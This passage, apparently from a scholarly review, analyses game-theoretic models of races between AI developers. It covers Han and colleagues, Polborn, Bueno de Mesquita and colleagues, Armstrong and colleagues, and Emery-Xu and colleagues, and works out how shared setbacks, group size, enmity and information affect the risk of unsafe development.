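Suppose a long race has individual setbacks with a probability of 0.4. Conditional safety is risk-dominant, so imitation favours it over being unsafe, even though two unsafe developers would average 1.2 each and two conditionally safe ones only 1. Han and colleagues conclude that policy should encourage risk-taking in long races like this one, for instance by monitoring developers less.

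A fully collective setback raises the threshold for conditional safety from 0.25 to 0.50, the same point at which all safe becomes better than all unsafe. Imitation then leads developers to the behaviour that is best for them jointly, so this reversed dilemma disappears. Han and colleagues therefore say that shared risk in a long race improves social welfare and reduces the need for regulation.

The conclusion depends on including conditionally safe developers. If developers can only be always safe or always unsafe, an individual setback produces an ordinary dilemma zone from 0.50 to 0.64, where they would do better to be safe but imitation favours being unsafe. A collective setback extends that zone to 0.74. The same change in γ can therefore remove one dilemma or enlarge another, depending on which strategies the model includes.

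In a long race, detection has a much stronger effect than sharing the setback. When a safe developer's rival is caught, the safe developer takes the whole market for that round. If an unsafe developer has a 50% chance of being caught in each round, an always-safe developer averages 1.8 against it instead of 0.6, before any setback. Safety is then risk-dominant at every setback probability, whether setbacks are individual or collective, and a detection rate of about 49% is enough for this. Han and colleagues also considered a penalty that takes away an unsafe developer's income for a large part of the remaining race once it is caught. In a long race this works as well as certain detection, but in a short one it changes nothing, since the developer can still win the prize.

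### The claim of robustness

The abstract of the 2019 version does not mention collective setbacks. Han and colleagues added the statement that their results "remain robust" under collective setbacks in a January 2020 preprint and kept it in the abstract of the journal version. The journal's appendix uses the same payoffs and thresholds for collective setbacks as the preprint's supporting information.

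The broad outline is robust, since innovation, dilemma and compliance zones appear in short races whatever the value of γ, and the right policy still depends on the length of the race. However, Han and colleagues acknowledge in the body of the preprint that sharing makes unsafe development more common in a long race. They also suggest that holding unsafe developers responsible for bad outcomes would help limit this.

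In the simulations across different race lengths, raising γ made unsafe play only slightly more common. The effect looked small because the simulations compared strategies at a setback probability of 0.6. At that probability, conditional safety is risk-dominant against unsafe play with either kind of setback, and always-safe play is not risk-dominant with either, so making the setback collective changes neither result. A collective setback would stop conditional safety from being risk-dominant at a probability of 0.4, and always-safe play at 0.7.

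A later paper, *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020), studies the same race with only always-safe and always-unsafe developers. Its summary of the long race prints the thresholds with "less than" signs, which would make safety preferable when setbacks are unlikely. The signs should be "greater than" to match the payoffs and the description under the paper's graphs.

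### Two failures instead of one

The robustness claim is about changing γ while holding everything else fixed. The calculations below change other assumptions in the matrix and do not appear in Han and colleagues' papers.

When both developers are unsafe, Han and colleagues multiply each one's payoff by 1 − p, whatever the value of γ. This is right for individual setbacks, since each developer suffers only from its own failure, and for collective setbacks if the two developers always fail together. If they fail independently and either failure ruins both, each keeps its payoff with probability (1 − p)², as in the example of Alder and Birch.

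In a short race, it is then better for both developers to be safe than for both to be unsafe when 1 > s(1 − p)², which means p > 0.18 if s = 1.5. Always playing safe becomes risk-dominant when p is above 0.71, compared with 0.78 for an individual setback. In a long race, the threshold for risk dominance falls from 0.64 to 0.61 instead of rising to 0.74. Sharing the loss now makes developers somewhat safer.

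As with Alder and Birch, the reversal depends on which developer has more to lose. In the long race, when setbacks are fully shared, a safe developer with an unsafe rival loses 0.6p on average to the rival's setbacks. An unsafe developer with an unsafe rival loses 2(1 − p)p, because it has something to lose only if it avoids a setback of its own. When p is below 0.7, the unsafe developer loses more, so sharing favours safety. In the short race the unsafe developer always loses more, because only it has a share of the prize to lose.

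The dilemma zone in the short race is nonetheless wider when setbacks are collective, running from 0.18 to 0.71 instead of from 0.33 to 0.78. Two unsafe developers now do so badly that they would prefer both to be safe once the setback probability exceeds 0.18, but imitation does not favour safety until it exceeds 0.71. Collective setbacks can still make developers safer even though the dilemma zone is wider. At a setback probability of 0.75, for example, imitation favours being safe if setbacks are collective but not if they are individual.

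Real failures are probably partly related, rather than completely independent or perfectly matched. The threshold in a short race then falls between 0.71 and 0.78, so sharing the setback makes developers safe only if disaster is very likely.

### A prize for the survivor

Han and colleagues assume that nobody wins the prize if an unsafe leader fails. But if Alder's system failed and hurt only Alder, Birch might still finish the race. Suppose that whichever developer survives takes the whole prize, and that failures are independent. The table shows the dilemma zone for a short race with s = 1.5 and only always-safe and always-unsafe developers.

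| Assumptions | Individual setback | Collective setback |
|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues' matrix | 0.33 to 0.78 | 0.33 to 0.78 |
| Either failure ruins both if setbacks are collective | 0.33 to 0.78 | 0.18 to 0.71 |
| The same, and a survivor takes the prize | 0.58 to 0.59 | 0.18 to 0.71 |

With individual setbacks, a survivor can take the prize, so a safe developer has a good chance of winning even though it is slower. Safety becomes risk-dominant at 0.59 instead of 0.78. The developers also have less to gain from agreeing to be safe, because if one unsafe developer fails, the other gets the prize. As a result, the dilemma zone almost disappears.

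A collective setback prevents either developer from winning the prize, which removes the safe developer's advantage and raises the threshold from 0.59 to 0.71. At a setback probability of 0.65, developers would tend towards safety if each bore only its own setback, but towards unsafe development if they shared it. The direction of the effect in a short race therefore depends on whether a careful developer could still win after a careless one failed. That is more plausible for a failed product or a lawsuit than for a disaster that shuts down the whole industry.

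### Retaliation without risk

Conditional safety looks much stronger than always-safe play in a long race, with a threshold of 0.25 instead of 0.64 when setbacks are individual. A conditionally safe developer with an unsafe rival is itself unsafe in every round but the first, but Han and colleagues leave this risk out of its payoff, which explains part of the advantage. With an individual setback, it earns more per round against an unsafe rival (2) than against a safe one (1).

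This would make sense if only the winner could have a setback, since the conditionally safe developer never catches up. In the 2019 version, a disaster could happen only after someone had finished the race, and Cimpeanu and colleagues tie the risk to the precautions the winner left out. But in the January 2020 version, Han and colleagues allow setbacks during the race and state that a developer that is safe half the time runs half the risk. By that rule, a conditionally safe developer that retaliates throughout a long race should run almost the full risk.

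If it does, it earns 2(1 − p) against an unsafe rival, the same as the rival earns. Conditional safety is then risk-dominant only above 0.50, even with an individual setback. The next table gives the long-race thresholds under the different assumptions.

| Assumptions | Always safe, individual | Always safe, collective | Conditionally safe, individual | Conditionally safe, collective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
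| Han and colleagues' matrix | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Retaliation carries the full risk | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The same, and either failure ruins both if setbacks are collective | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.29 |

For conditionally safe developers, sharing the setback can therefore raise the threshold, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on which of these assumptions holds. If retaliation carries the full risk and the developers fail together, sharing has no effect, because a retaliating developer was already exposed to a setback.

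Penalising retaliation also weakens the case for encouraging risk in a long race. Without detection, the reversed dilemma at setback probabilities between 0.25 and 0.50 disappears, even when setbacks are individual. It remains when detection is fairly good. With a 50% chance of being caught in each round, always-safe play is risk-dominant at any setback probability, although the developers would earn more if both were unsafe when that probability is below 0.33.

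The threat of retaliation can also deter carelessness in a short race. If either developer's failure ruins both, a careless leader has to worry that its rival will cut corners in response and destroy the prize. Conditional safety then becomes risk-dominant at about 0.53, well below the 0.71 for always-safe play. The threat works only if the rival would take the risk, and carrying it out makes a disaster more likely.

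### Whose welfare

Han and colleagues write that shared risk improves social welfare in a long race, by which they mean the developers' average payoff. They say that AI development should also benefit interested users in society, but the payoffs include only the developers' income, costs, prizes and setbacks. This leaves out harm to anyone else and any benefit that users get from faster progress.

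In the long race with a setback probability of 0.4, two safe developers earn a total of 2 per round and two unsafe ones earn 2.4 after allowing for setbacks. A collective setback that leads both to be unsafe therefore improves welfare by 0.4 per round by Han and colleagues' measure. If the developers fail together and a failure also does the public harm averaging h per round of the race, the public's expected loss is 0.4h per round. This cancels the improvement when h reaches 1, a quarter of the income the market provides per round. A failure that wipes out a careful competitor along with the careless one could easily do that much harm to people outside the race.

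## Adding more developers

A developer with more rivals is more likely to face an unsafe one, but its own choices have less influence on who wins. Whether a larger field is more dangerous depends on how a model weighs these effects. Han and colleagues find that adding developers to a short race widens the range of risks over which unsafe development occurs. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that more firms mean more risk. However, Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, finds that a race in which any failure destroys everybody is most dangerous with two developers. The results differ mostly because the models make different assumptions about how much a developer can gain by taking more risk, and about whether the developers' failures are one event or several.

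### A short race with more than two developers

Han and colleagues draw groups of N developers at random from their population of 100 and let each group race. In a short race, only the prize matters. If all N developers are safe, they finish together and each gets 1/N of the prize. If any are unsafe, the unsafe ones finish first and split the prize.

For larger groups, the test of risk dominance treats every possible number of safe rivals as equally likely. In a race of five, each developer has four rivals, so the test assigns a one-in-five chance to each number of safe rivals from zero to four.

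A safe developer wins something only if all its rivals are safe, and then averages B/(NW) per round. An unsafe developer gets the whole prize if it is the only unsafe one, half if there are two, and so on down to 1/N. Its payoffs across these cases add up to (1 − p) × H<sub>N</sub> × sB/W, where H<sub>N</sub> is 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/N. Safety is risk-dominant when 1/N is greater than (1 − p) × H<sub>N</sub> × s, which gives

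p > 1 − 1/(N × H<sub>N</sub> × s).

For two developers, H<sub>N</sub> is 1.5 and the formula is again 1 − 1/(3s). With s = 1.5, the threshold rises from 0.78 for two developers to 0.94 for five. The sharing parameter γ does not appear in this formula either.

Once p exceeds 0.33, developers do better if they are all safe than if they are all unsafe. This threshold doesn't depend on the number of developers, because they split one prize either way. As developers are added, the lower end of the dilemma zone therefore stays at 0.33, while the upper end rises from 0.78 to 0.94.

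Han and colleagues explain that a larger group is more likely to contain at least one unsafe developer, who then wins. The incentive to be unsafe also grows. In a race for a prize of 100, a developer that abandons safety while its rivals stay safe can raise its winnings from 50 to 100 if it has one rival, and from 20 to 100 if it has four. With five developers, everyone being safe is an equilibrium only if the probability of a setback is above 0.87, compared with 0.67 for two.

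Giving every number of safe rivals the same weight favours safety. If a laboratory thought that each of its four rivals was equally likely to be safe or unsafe, independently of the others, the chance that all four were safe would be only 1 in 16, and being safe would do better on average only above 0.98.

Han and colleagues multiply a safe developer's payoff by 1 − γp whether one or four of its rivals are unsafe. This assumption fits developers who all fail together. If they fail independently and any failure ruins everyone, four unsafe rivals are much more dangerous than one. The next table compares the two assumptions for s = 1.5.

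| Developers | All safe is better above, original payoffs | Safe is risk-dominant above, original payoffs | All safe is better above, any failure ruins all | Safe is risk-dominant above, any failure ruins all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.94 | 0.08 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.94 |

Sharing the setback now favours safety a little in groups of every size, as it did for two developers. This does not offset the effect of adding developers, since five with collective setbacks have a higher threshold (0.88) than two with individual ones (0.78). Yet whenever the setback probability is above 0.08, the five would be better off if all were safe. Even at 0.08, there is a 34% chance that at least one of five unsafe developers causes a setback for them all.

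Whether a shared setback makes developers more or less safe still depends on whether a survivor can take the prize. If setbacks are individual and the fastest surviving developers split the prize, the threshold at which safety becomes risk-dominant is 0.59 with two developers and 0.80 with five. A collective setback raises the threshold for five developers to 0.88. Adding developers makes a short race less safe under all of these assumptions.

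### A long race with more than two developers

In a long race, developers earn mainly from the market rather than the prize. Han and colleagues keep the market at a fixed size, so each extra developer reduces the others' share, but every safe developer still pays the full cost of precautions. If the market were worth 4 per round, as in the two-developer race, five safe developers would each get 0.8 and spend 1 on precautions. For larger groups, Han and colleagues use a market worth 6.

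A conditionally safe developer now stays safe only if everyone in the group was safe in the previous round, so a single unsafe developer makes all the conditionally safe ones unsafe in the next round. With no detection and s = 1.5, the payoffs imply these thresholds.

| Developers | All safe is better above | Conditionally safe, individual | Conditionally safe, collective | Always safe, individual | Always safe, collective |
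|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

With individual setbacks, conditional safety is risk-dominant above a threshold of c/b, the cost of precautions divided by the value of the market, no matter how many developers there are. With fully collective setbacks, this threshold is multiplied by the number of developers. If c/b is 0.17, sharing the setback raises the threshold to 0.33 for two developers and 0.83 for five.

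As in the two-developer race, this gap depends on the assumption that developers who retaliate face no risk from their own unsafe work. If retaliation carried the full risk and all the developers failed together, the threshold would be N × c/b for both kinds of setback.

Precautions are harder to justify in a larger group because more developers split a fixed market. Five unsafe developers earn 1.2 each per round before setbacks. Precautions would cost them most of that, so they do better without precautions unless failure is very likely. If the market grew in proportion to the number of developers, they would still do better if all were safe whenever the probability of failure was above 0.33.

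In the always-safe figures for five developers, sharing the setback slightly lowers the threshold. This happens because an always-safe developer with several unsafe rivals earns less than it spends on precautions, so a setback that removes a fraction of its payoff reduces its loss. No real accident would make a developer better off in this way, and treating the setback as a fixed sum avoids the problem.

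### A disaster set by the least careful developer

Polborn starts with the example of the race for the atomic bomb during the Second World War. Some physicists feared that a nuclear explosion would start a chain reaction in the atmosphere and kill everyone, including the people who had built the bomb. They did not know whether this could happen, but the laws of physics were the same for the American and German projects.

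In Polborn's model, each developer i chooses how loosely to restrict its technology, a level x<sub>i</sub>. A looser system is more powerful, which helps in the competition that follows. There is also a critical level, unknown in advance, at which the technology destroys everybody. It is the same for all the developers, so the risk depends only on the loosest level that anyone chooses, x<sub>max</sub>. The function F gives the chance of a catastrophe at that level. This is a weakest-link risk, and developer i's expected payoff is

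U<sub>i</sub> = [1 − F(x<sub>max</sub>)] × π<sub>i</sub> × x<sub>i</sub><sup>α</sup>/(x<sub>1</sub><sup>α</sup> + ... + x<sub>N</sub><sup>α</sup>) − F(x<sub>max</sub>).

A catastrophe counts as −1, surviving without the prize as 0, and winning as the prize value π<sub>i</sub>. A developer with a prize value of 0.1 would accept one extra percentage point of catastrophe risk to raise its chance of winning by ten points.

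The fraction containing x<sub>i</sub> is the developer's chance of winning, or its market share if the developers split the market. The contest responsiveness, α, measures how strongly that chance depends on how powerful the developer's system is. With two developers, one that is 10% looser than the other wins 57% of the time when α is 3 and 95% of the time when α is 30.

The least careful developer sets the risk of a catastrophe. Any developer that is more careful can therefore lower its safety to that level without making a catastrophe more likely, and doing so improves its chance of winning. So in any equilibrium where each developer settles on a fixed safety level, all of them choose the same level, even if some value the prize much more than others.

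Maximal recklessness is always an equilibrium, again because of the cancellation effect. If everyone else has dropped all restrictions, a developer that keeps some loses ground without making itself or anyone else safer.

A more cautious common level can also be an equilibrium if no developer gains by loosening further. The developer that values the prize most has the most to gain from loosening, so its preferences alone determine which levels can last. If four cautious developers want to stay at a level but a fifth wants to loosen, the fifth will do so and the others will follow.

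Economists had already studied weakest-link risks in settings without competition. Suppose several landowners each build a stretch of the same sea wall, and the height of the lowest stretch determines whether the land floods. A landowner gains nothing by building higher than a neighbour, and can't free-ride on a neighbour's higher wall. As Polborn recounts, Jack Hirshleifer showed in 1983 that people contribute considerably more to this kind of public good than to an ordinary one, where the contributions add up. Polborn's developers have an additional reason to cut back on safety, because the least safe developer is the most likely to win the prize.

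Hirshleifer also argued that people facing a weakest-link risk would naturally coordinate on the best equilibrium. Polborn focuses on this equilibrium, the safest one, when comparing groups of different sizes. This is a substantial assumption, because no developer would gain by deviating alone from the more reckless equilibria either.

### Why two developers are the worst number

In Polborn's numerical example, the risk of a catastrophe rises in proportion to looseness. At the safest equilibrium, its probability is

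1/[1 + N²/(N − 1) × (1 + π/N)/(απ)],

where π is the highest prize value among the developers. With π = 0.1 and α = 3, the part after "1 +" is 4 × 1.05/0.3 = 14 for two developers, which gives a probability of 1/15, or 6.7%. For five developers it is 21.25, which gives 4.5%. When α is 30, the same calculation gives 42% for two developers and 32% for five.

The risk falls because a slight loosening raises a developer's chance of winning by less when it has more rivals. At α = 3, being 1% looser than the rest adds about 0.75 percentage points to that chance against one rival and about 0.48 against four. A developer without rivals gains nothing from loosening, so it has no reason to run any risk. The risk is therefore zero with one developer, highest with two, and lower with each developer added after that.

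What a developer stands to lose by loosening hardly changes as the group grows. A developer that causes a catastrophe suffers its own destruction in full, however many others it destroys. Ordinary pollution is different, because a firm in a larger group often bears a smaller share of the harm it causes and so pollutes more. A catastrophe also takes away the developer's chance of the prize. That chance is smaller in a larger group, but the difference lowers the total loss only from 1.05 with two developers to 1.02 with five.

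However, the formula covers only very small changes. Polborn's full condition requires that no developer gains by loosening by any amount, which is harder to meet in larger groups. For example, if α is 30 and five developers share a 32% risk, a developer that loosens by 5% raises the risk to 33.6% but increases its chance of winning from 20% to 52%. Its expected payoff improves from −0.306 to −0.302, so the five would not stay at 32%. The table gives the risk at the safest equilibrium when developers can make changes of any size.

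| Developers | Small changes only, α = 3 | Changes of any size, α = 3 | Small changes only, α = 30 | Changes of any size, α = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 42% | 42% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 6.1% | 39% | 40% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 4.7% | 32% | 38% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 3.4% | 21% | 34% |

The risk still falls as developers join, but much more slowly when the contest is very responsive.

Large changes also explain most of the disagreement with Han and colleagues. In their model, developers can only be safe or unsafe, and in a short race a lone unsafe developer is certain to finish first. Switching from safe to unsafe when everyone else is safe therefore raises a developer's share of the prize from 1/N to the whole, a gain of half the prize with two developers and four fifths with five. With more rivals, a small advantage is worth less but a decisive one is worth more. Whether another competitor makes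 a race safer therefore depends on whether cutting corners on safety gives a developer a small advantage or the whole market.

### Limits of the group-size result

Even in Polborn's model, an additional developer can increase the danger if it is more reckless than the others. When α is 3, two developers with prize values of 0.05 face a 3.5% risk at the safest equilibrium. A third developer with the same prize value lowers the risk to 3.2%, but a more reckless one, with a prize value of 0.1, raises it to 6.1%.

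Polborn proves that risk is highest with two developers only for prize values up to 1, where a developer gains no more by winning than it loses in a setback. A developer with a prize value above 1 would rather take an even chance of winning or dying than survive without the prize, and Polborn reasonably expects almost everyone to refuse that gamble. But a setback might be a bankruptcy or a lost licence instead of a death, and a start-up could easily value a dominant position in AI at ten times what it stands to lose. With a prize value of 10 and α = 1, the risk rises from 29% with two developers to 35% with four before it begins to fall.

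If the contest is responsive enough, the number of developers makes no difference. Polborn shows that above some value of α, maximal recklessness is the only equilibrium, even if the developers care very little about the prize. For example, if α is 30 and dropping every restriction carries a 30% risk, neither two developers nor five would hold back, because the lowest level of risk that either group could sustain is above 30%. Polborn notes that this may change if a more powerful system is more expensive to build, because the expense gives developers a separate reason to stop.

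### If each developer bore only its own failure

Polborn does not consider individual setbacks, but the model can show what they would change. Suppose a failure costs only the developer responsible, and nobody takes over a failed rival's share of the prize. A developer considering becoming looser than the others faces the same choice as under a collective setback, since it would be setting its own risk in either case. But being more careful than the others, which brings no benefit under a collective setback, now lowers the developer's own risk.

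The more reckless equilibria therefore disappear, including maximal recklessness. When α is 1 and the prize value is 0.1, only the safest equilibrium remains, and each developer's risk is 2.3% with two developers and 1.5% with five. With collective setbacks, any common level from that one up to maximal recklessness would be an equilibrium.

When α is 3 or 30, the safest equilibrium disappears too. Two developers who each run a 6.7% risk have an expected payoff of 0.933 × 0.05 − 0.067 = −0.02 each. A developer that took no risk would get 0, so it would rather give up the prize. Its rival could then win while taking almost no risk, which would tempt the first developer to compete again. The developers could therefore be in equilibrium only by varying their risk levels unpredictably.

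The danger in such a contest is nevertheless limited. Each developer can secure a payoff of 0 by taking no risk, so none will accept an expected loss. Because the developers compete for a prize worth 0.1 in total, their probabilities of failure cannot add up to more than 10%, for any number of developers and any responsiveness. With a collective setback, by contrast, two developers face a risk of at least 42% when α is 30. Each then expects to lose 0.39, but neither can avoid that loss by being careful, because the other could still cause a setback that harms both.

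Polborn also applies the model to criminal gangs fighting over a city. More violence helps a gang win, but if the violence passes some unknown level, the government may crack down on every gang. The model explains why gangs may fail to restrain themselves under this group penalty, even though they all want to avoid it. If the government cracked down only on the gang that passed that level, each gang would have something to gain by being less violent than its rivals.

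Sharing the setback is a disadvantage in this contest because of the common critical level, and not only because everyone suffers. Suppose instead that each developer can cause a disaster independently and that any disaster destroys them all. A careful developer can then reduce the total danger, because its own risk adds to its rivals' risks. The rivals' risks reduce the value of all its options in the same proportion, so it makes the same choice as it would with an individual setback, and the reckless equilibria disappear again.

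If developers make separate mistakes, adding more of them increases the total danger even though each is more careful, because each new developer brings its own chance of ruining the rest. When α is 1 and the prize value is 0.1, two developers each run a 2.3% risk and five each run a 1.5% risk, but the chance of at least one disaster rises from 4.6% to 7.5%. The finding that two is the worst number of developers therefore also holds only if they share a single hidden danger.

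The similarity of developers' systems may also affect when firms release them. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that the advantage of being first can lead competing firms to deploy earlier than they would if they maximized their joint profit. Premature deployment is more likely when their technologies are closely correlated. Competition can also lead a firm to enter too late because it waits to learn from its rivals' experiments.

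### Dividing resources between speed and safety

In Polborn's earlier model, the only downside of restrictions is a loss of competitive strength. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, each firm must divide limited resources between speed and safety. The firms are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Spending on speed improves a firm's chance of being first, while spending on safety makes a catastrophe less likely but delays AGI.

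According to the paper's abstract, dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts some resources from safety to speed. Together, the firms advance faster, and the conditional risk (the chance of a catastrophe if somebody builds AGI) rises. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda work, adds in a summary that each firm devotes a larger share of its own resources to speed as more firms enter.

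Dividing the same resources among more firms can reduce safety even if their priorities stay the same. A single firm with 100 units of resources that spends half on safety has 50 units for making one system safe. Five firms with 20 units each that also spend half have only 10 each for their own systems, and if they keep their safety work secret, they may all spend those units on the same problems. Sharing the work would recover much of what they lose.

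A fixed pool of resources suits an industry that a government breaks up or allows to merge. It is less suitable when a new company enters with its own money, which adds to the total. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues analyze resources per firm separately. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but whether they raise or lower the conditional risk depends on whether the market is above or below a critical size. UChicago Harris reports that extra resources may improve safety when there are few firms, because developers can then invest more in both safety and capability. A limit on computing power could therefore make a field with few firms less safe.

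Once the market grows past the critical size, the expected value of achieving AGI also turns from positive to negative for a firm, but firms race to achieve AGI anyway. As Dziuda explains in the UChicago Harris summary, a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

An invented example shows how this depends on a collective setback. Suppose AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it if all goes well, every firm loses 400 in a catastrophe, and the chance of a catastrophe is 30% whoever wins. The winner expects 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 400 = −50, while a firm that stays out as a rival builds AGI expects −120. Winning is therefore worth 70 more than letting a rival win, even though all the firms would prefer that nobody built AGI.

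If only the winner lost 400 in a catastrophe, the winner would still expect −50 but a firm that stayed out would expect 0, so no firm would enter. With these values, an individual setback deters entry once the chance of a catastrophe exceeds 20%. If a rival is certain to go ahead, a collective setback does not deter a firm at any probability below 100%, because the firm's expected loss from a catastrophe (120 in this example) is the same whether or not it enters.

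A single firm would behave differently, because it could prevent the catastrophe by staying out. A firm in a small group has some of the same power, since its withdrawal might delay AGI or persuade others to stop. A shared loss stops restraining a firm only when the firm believes AGI will arrive whether or not it takes part, which is easier to believe when there are many competitors.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one firm can convincingly promise to move more slowly and spend more on safety, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. A government project that puts safety before speed could have a similar effect on private developers. Bueno de Mesquita suggests that firms may also support regulation out of self-interest, because common rules reduce the pressure to give up safety to keep pace. The model is therefore compatible with a firm investing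 heavily in a race while calling for limits on it.

### The assumptions behind each result

| Model | Effect of more developers | Assumptions that produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues, short race | Safety becomes risk-dominant only at a higher setback probability | A lone unsafe developer takes the whole prize, while safe developers split it among more people |
| Han and colleagues, long race | All safe is better for the developers only at a higher setback probability | The market stays the same size, and every safe developer pays the full cost of precautions |
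| Polborn | The safest equilibrium becomes safer with each developer after the second | All face one hidden danger, the prize is worth less than survival, and the most reckless developer's prize value stays the same |
| Polborn's contest with independent disasters, α = 1 | Each developer is more careful, but the total risk rises | Every developer adds its own chance of destroying all the others |
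| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | The firms move faster and the conditional risk rises | Speed and safety compete for a fixed pool of resources |

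## Weighing disaster against losing to a rival

In the last example, a firm that stayed out of the race lost nothing if its rival succeeded. But many developers and governments would see a rival's success as a serious loss. A shared disaster gives them a reason to be careful only to the extent that they consider it worse than the rival winning. A developer that considers the two equally bad loses nothing by gambling once it has fallen behind.

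### Capability, safety and enmity

Armstrong and colleagues built this comparison into their model. Each team has a capability, meaning how fast it could build the system without precautions. It chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the system first. The winner's safety level is also the probability that the system works. If the system fails, every team suffers a disaster.

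A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the other teams. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, and one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmities above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

Suppose Alder's capability is 0.2 higher than Birch's, and both laboratories know this. Birch can win only by choosing a level of safety more than 0.2 below Alder's. If enmity is 0.25 and Alder chooses a safety of 0.8, Birch's expected payoff from letting Alder win is 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. To win, Birch would have to cut its safety to just under 0.6, which would give it an expected payoff of just under 0.6, so it gains nothing by overtaking. If Alder chose 0.9 instead, Birch could get almost 0.7 by winning and only 0.675 by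 losing, so it would overtake. The highest safety Alder can choose without being overtaken is 0.8, which leaves a 20% risk of disaster.

If enmity is 1, Birch gets nothing from Alder's success, however safe Alder is, so Birch will overtake whenever it has some chance of succeeding. To stay ahead, Alder has to cut its safety to 0.2, at which point Birch could win only by taking no precautions, which would make disaster certain. The risk of disaster is now 80%. Alder's expected payoff falls from 0.8 to 0.2 and Birch's from 0.6 to 0, although neither laboratory has become less capable.

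In general, the leader's safety is its lead divided by enmity, capped at 1. The disaster is equally bad for both laboratories in every case. The cases differ only in how each laboratory views the other's success.

Birch would decide differently if the setback were individual, meaning that a failure ruined only the winner and left the loser no worse off than if the winner had succeeded. With an enmity of 0.25, Birch would then get 0.75 for certain by letting Alder win, so Alder could raise its safety to 0.95 before Birch wanted to overtake. The table gives the risk of failure when Alder's lead is 0.2.

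| Enmity | Failure ruins both | Failure ruins only the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 20% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 30% |
| 1 | 80% | 80% |

Making the setback collective raises the risk unless enmity is 1, because Birch suffers from Alder's failures even if it holds back. Losing is therefore less attractive to Birch, so it has more reason to try to win, and Alder has to give up more safety to stay ahead. At an enmity of 1, Birch gets nothing from losing either way, so the kind of setback makes no difference.

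Enmity is easier to change than the technology. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* examines an agreement under which the winner would donate part of any extremely large profits to good causes. Losing then matters less, because the winner keeps less of the prize. Suppose enmity is 0.5, the winner donates half, and the firms consider a donation only 20% as bad as a disaster. They behave as if enmity were about 0.28, and the risk with a lead of 0.2 falls from 60% to 28%. The agreement takes effect only if every firm joins. The winner must also keep its promise, and a firm with that much money might be powerful enough to obstruct the courts.

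### What the teams know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues average the risk over all the capabilities that teams might have, in three situations. In the first, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. They compare this to AI research at the time, when organisations knew their resources but not how difficult AI would be or which approach would produce it. In the private case, each team knows only its own capability, and in the public case, every team knows everyone's.

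The table applies their formulas to capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. A team can then make up for any lack of capability by dropping its precautions.

| Teams | Enmity | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0% | 47% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.25 | 20% | 58% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

The risk is lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, because a team that can't tell whether it is ahead or behind has less reason to think that cutting corners will change the result. With private information, weak teams take the most risk. If there are two teams and enmity is 1, each team's safety is half its capability. With public information, the danger comes when teams learn that their capabilities are close, while a team with a large lead can be careful without losing.

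More teams usually mean more risk, but they can lower it when information is private and capabilities vary widely. If capabilities range from 0 to 6 and enmity is 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 2.1% to 0.5%. A weak team can win only if all the others are weak too, which becomes less likely as teams join. With public information, the same change raises the risk from 8% to 19%, because the two best teams are more likely to be close in capability.

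These results depend on the highest score always winning. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes that assumption for two states developing a dangerous military technology, so that luck also helps determine the winner. As before, a disaster affects both states equally.

### Decisive races

Emery-Xu and colleagues use decisiveness, m, to measure how much a small lead matters. A state whose score is higher than its rival's by k wins with probability 1/(1 + e<sup>−mk</sup>), where e is the constant 2.718, not enmity. A lead of 0.1 wins 52% of the time when m is 1, 73% when it is 10, and 99% when it is 50. Armstrong and colleagues' model is the extreme case in which any lead guarantees a win.

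Decisiveness has its clearest effect on two states that know they are equally capable. The model's payoffs lead each to choose a safety level of 2 divided by the product of decisiveness and enmity, capped at 1. With an enmity of 0.9, they take no risk when decisiveness is 2, but the risk rises to 56% when it is 5 and 78% when it is 10. At low decisiveness, cutting corners hardly improves a state's chance of winning, so the fear of a shared disaster is enough to keep it careful.

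Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that risk rises with decisiveness when states have no information or only private information, unless the risk is zero. With public information, they prove only that an extremely decisive race is riskier than an extremely indecisive one. In their simulations of this case, risk rises sharply, then falls slightly once decisiveness passes 20.

Whether states should reveal their capabilities also depends on decisiveness. In one simulation with enmity at 0.9 and capabilities ranging from 0 to 1.44, public information is safer than private information when decisiveness is below 6 and riskier when it is above 6. As a race becomes less decisive, rivals that know they are close increase their caution faster than states that can't see each other's capabilities. The danger of openness can be small even in a very decisive race. For the same enmity and range of capabilities,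 Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a risk of about 49% with either private or public information, and 20% if the states know nothing.

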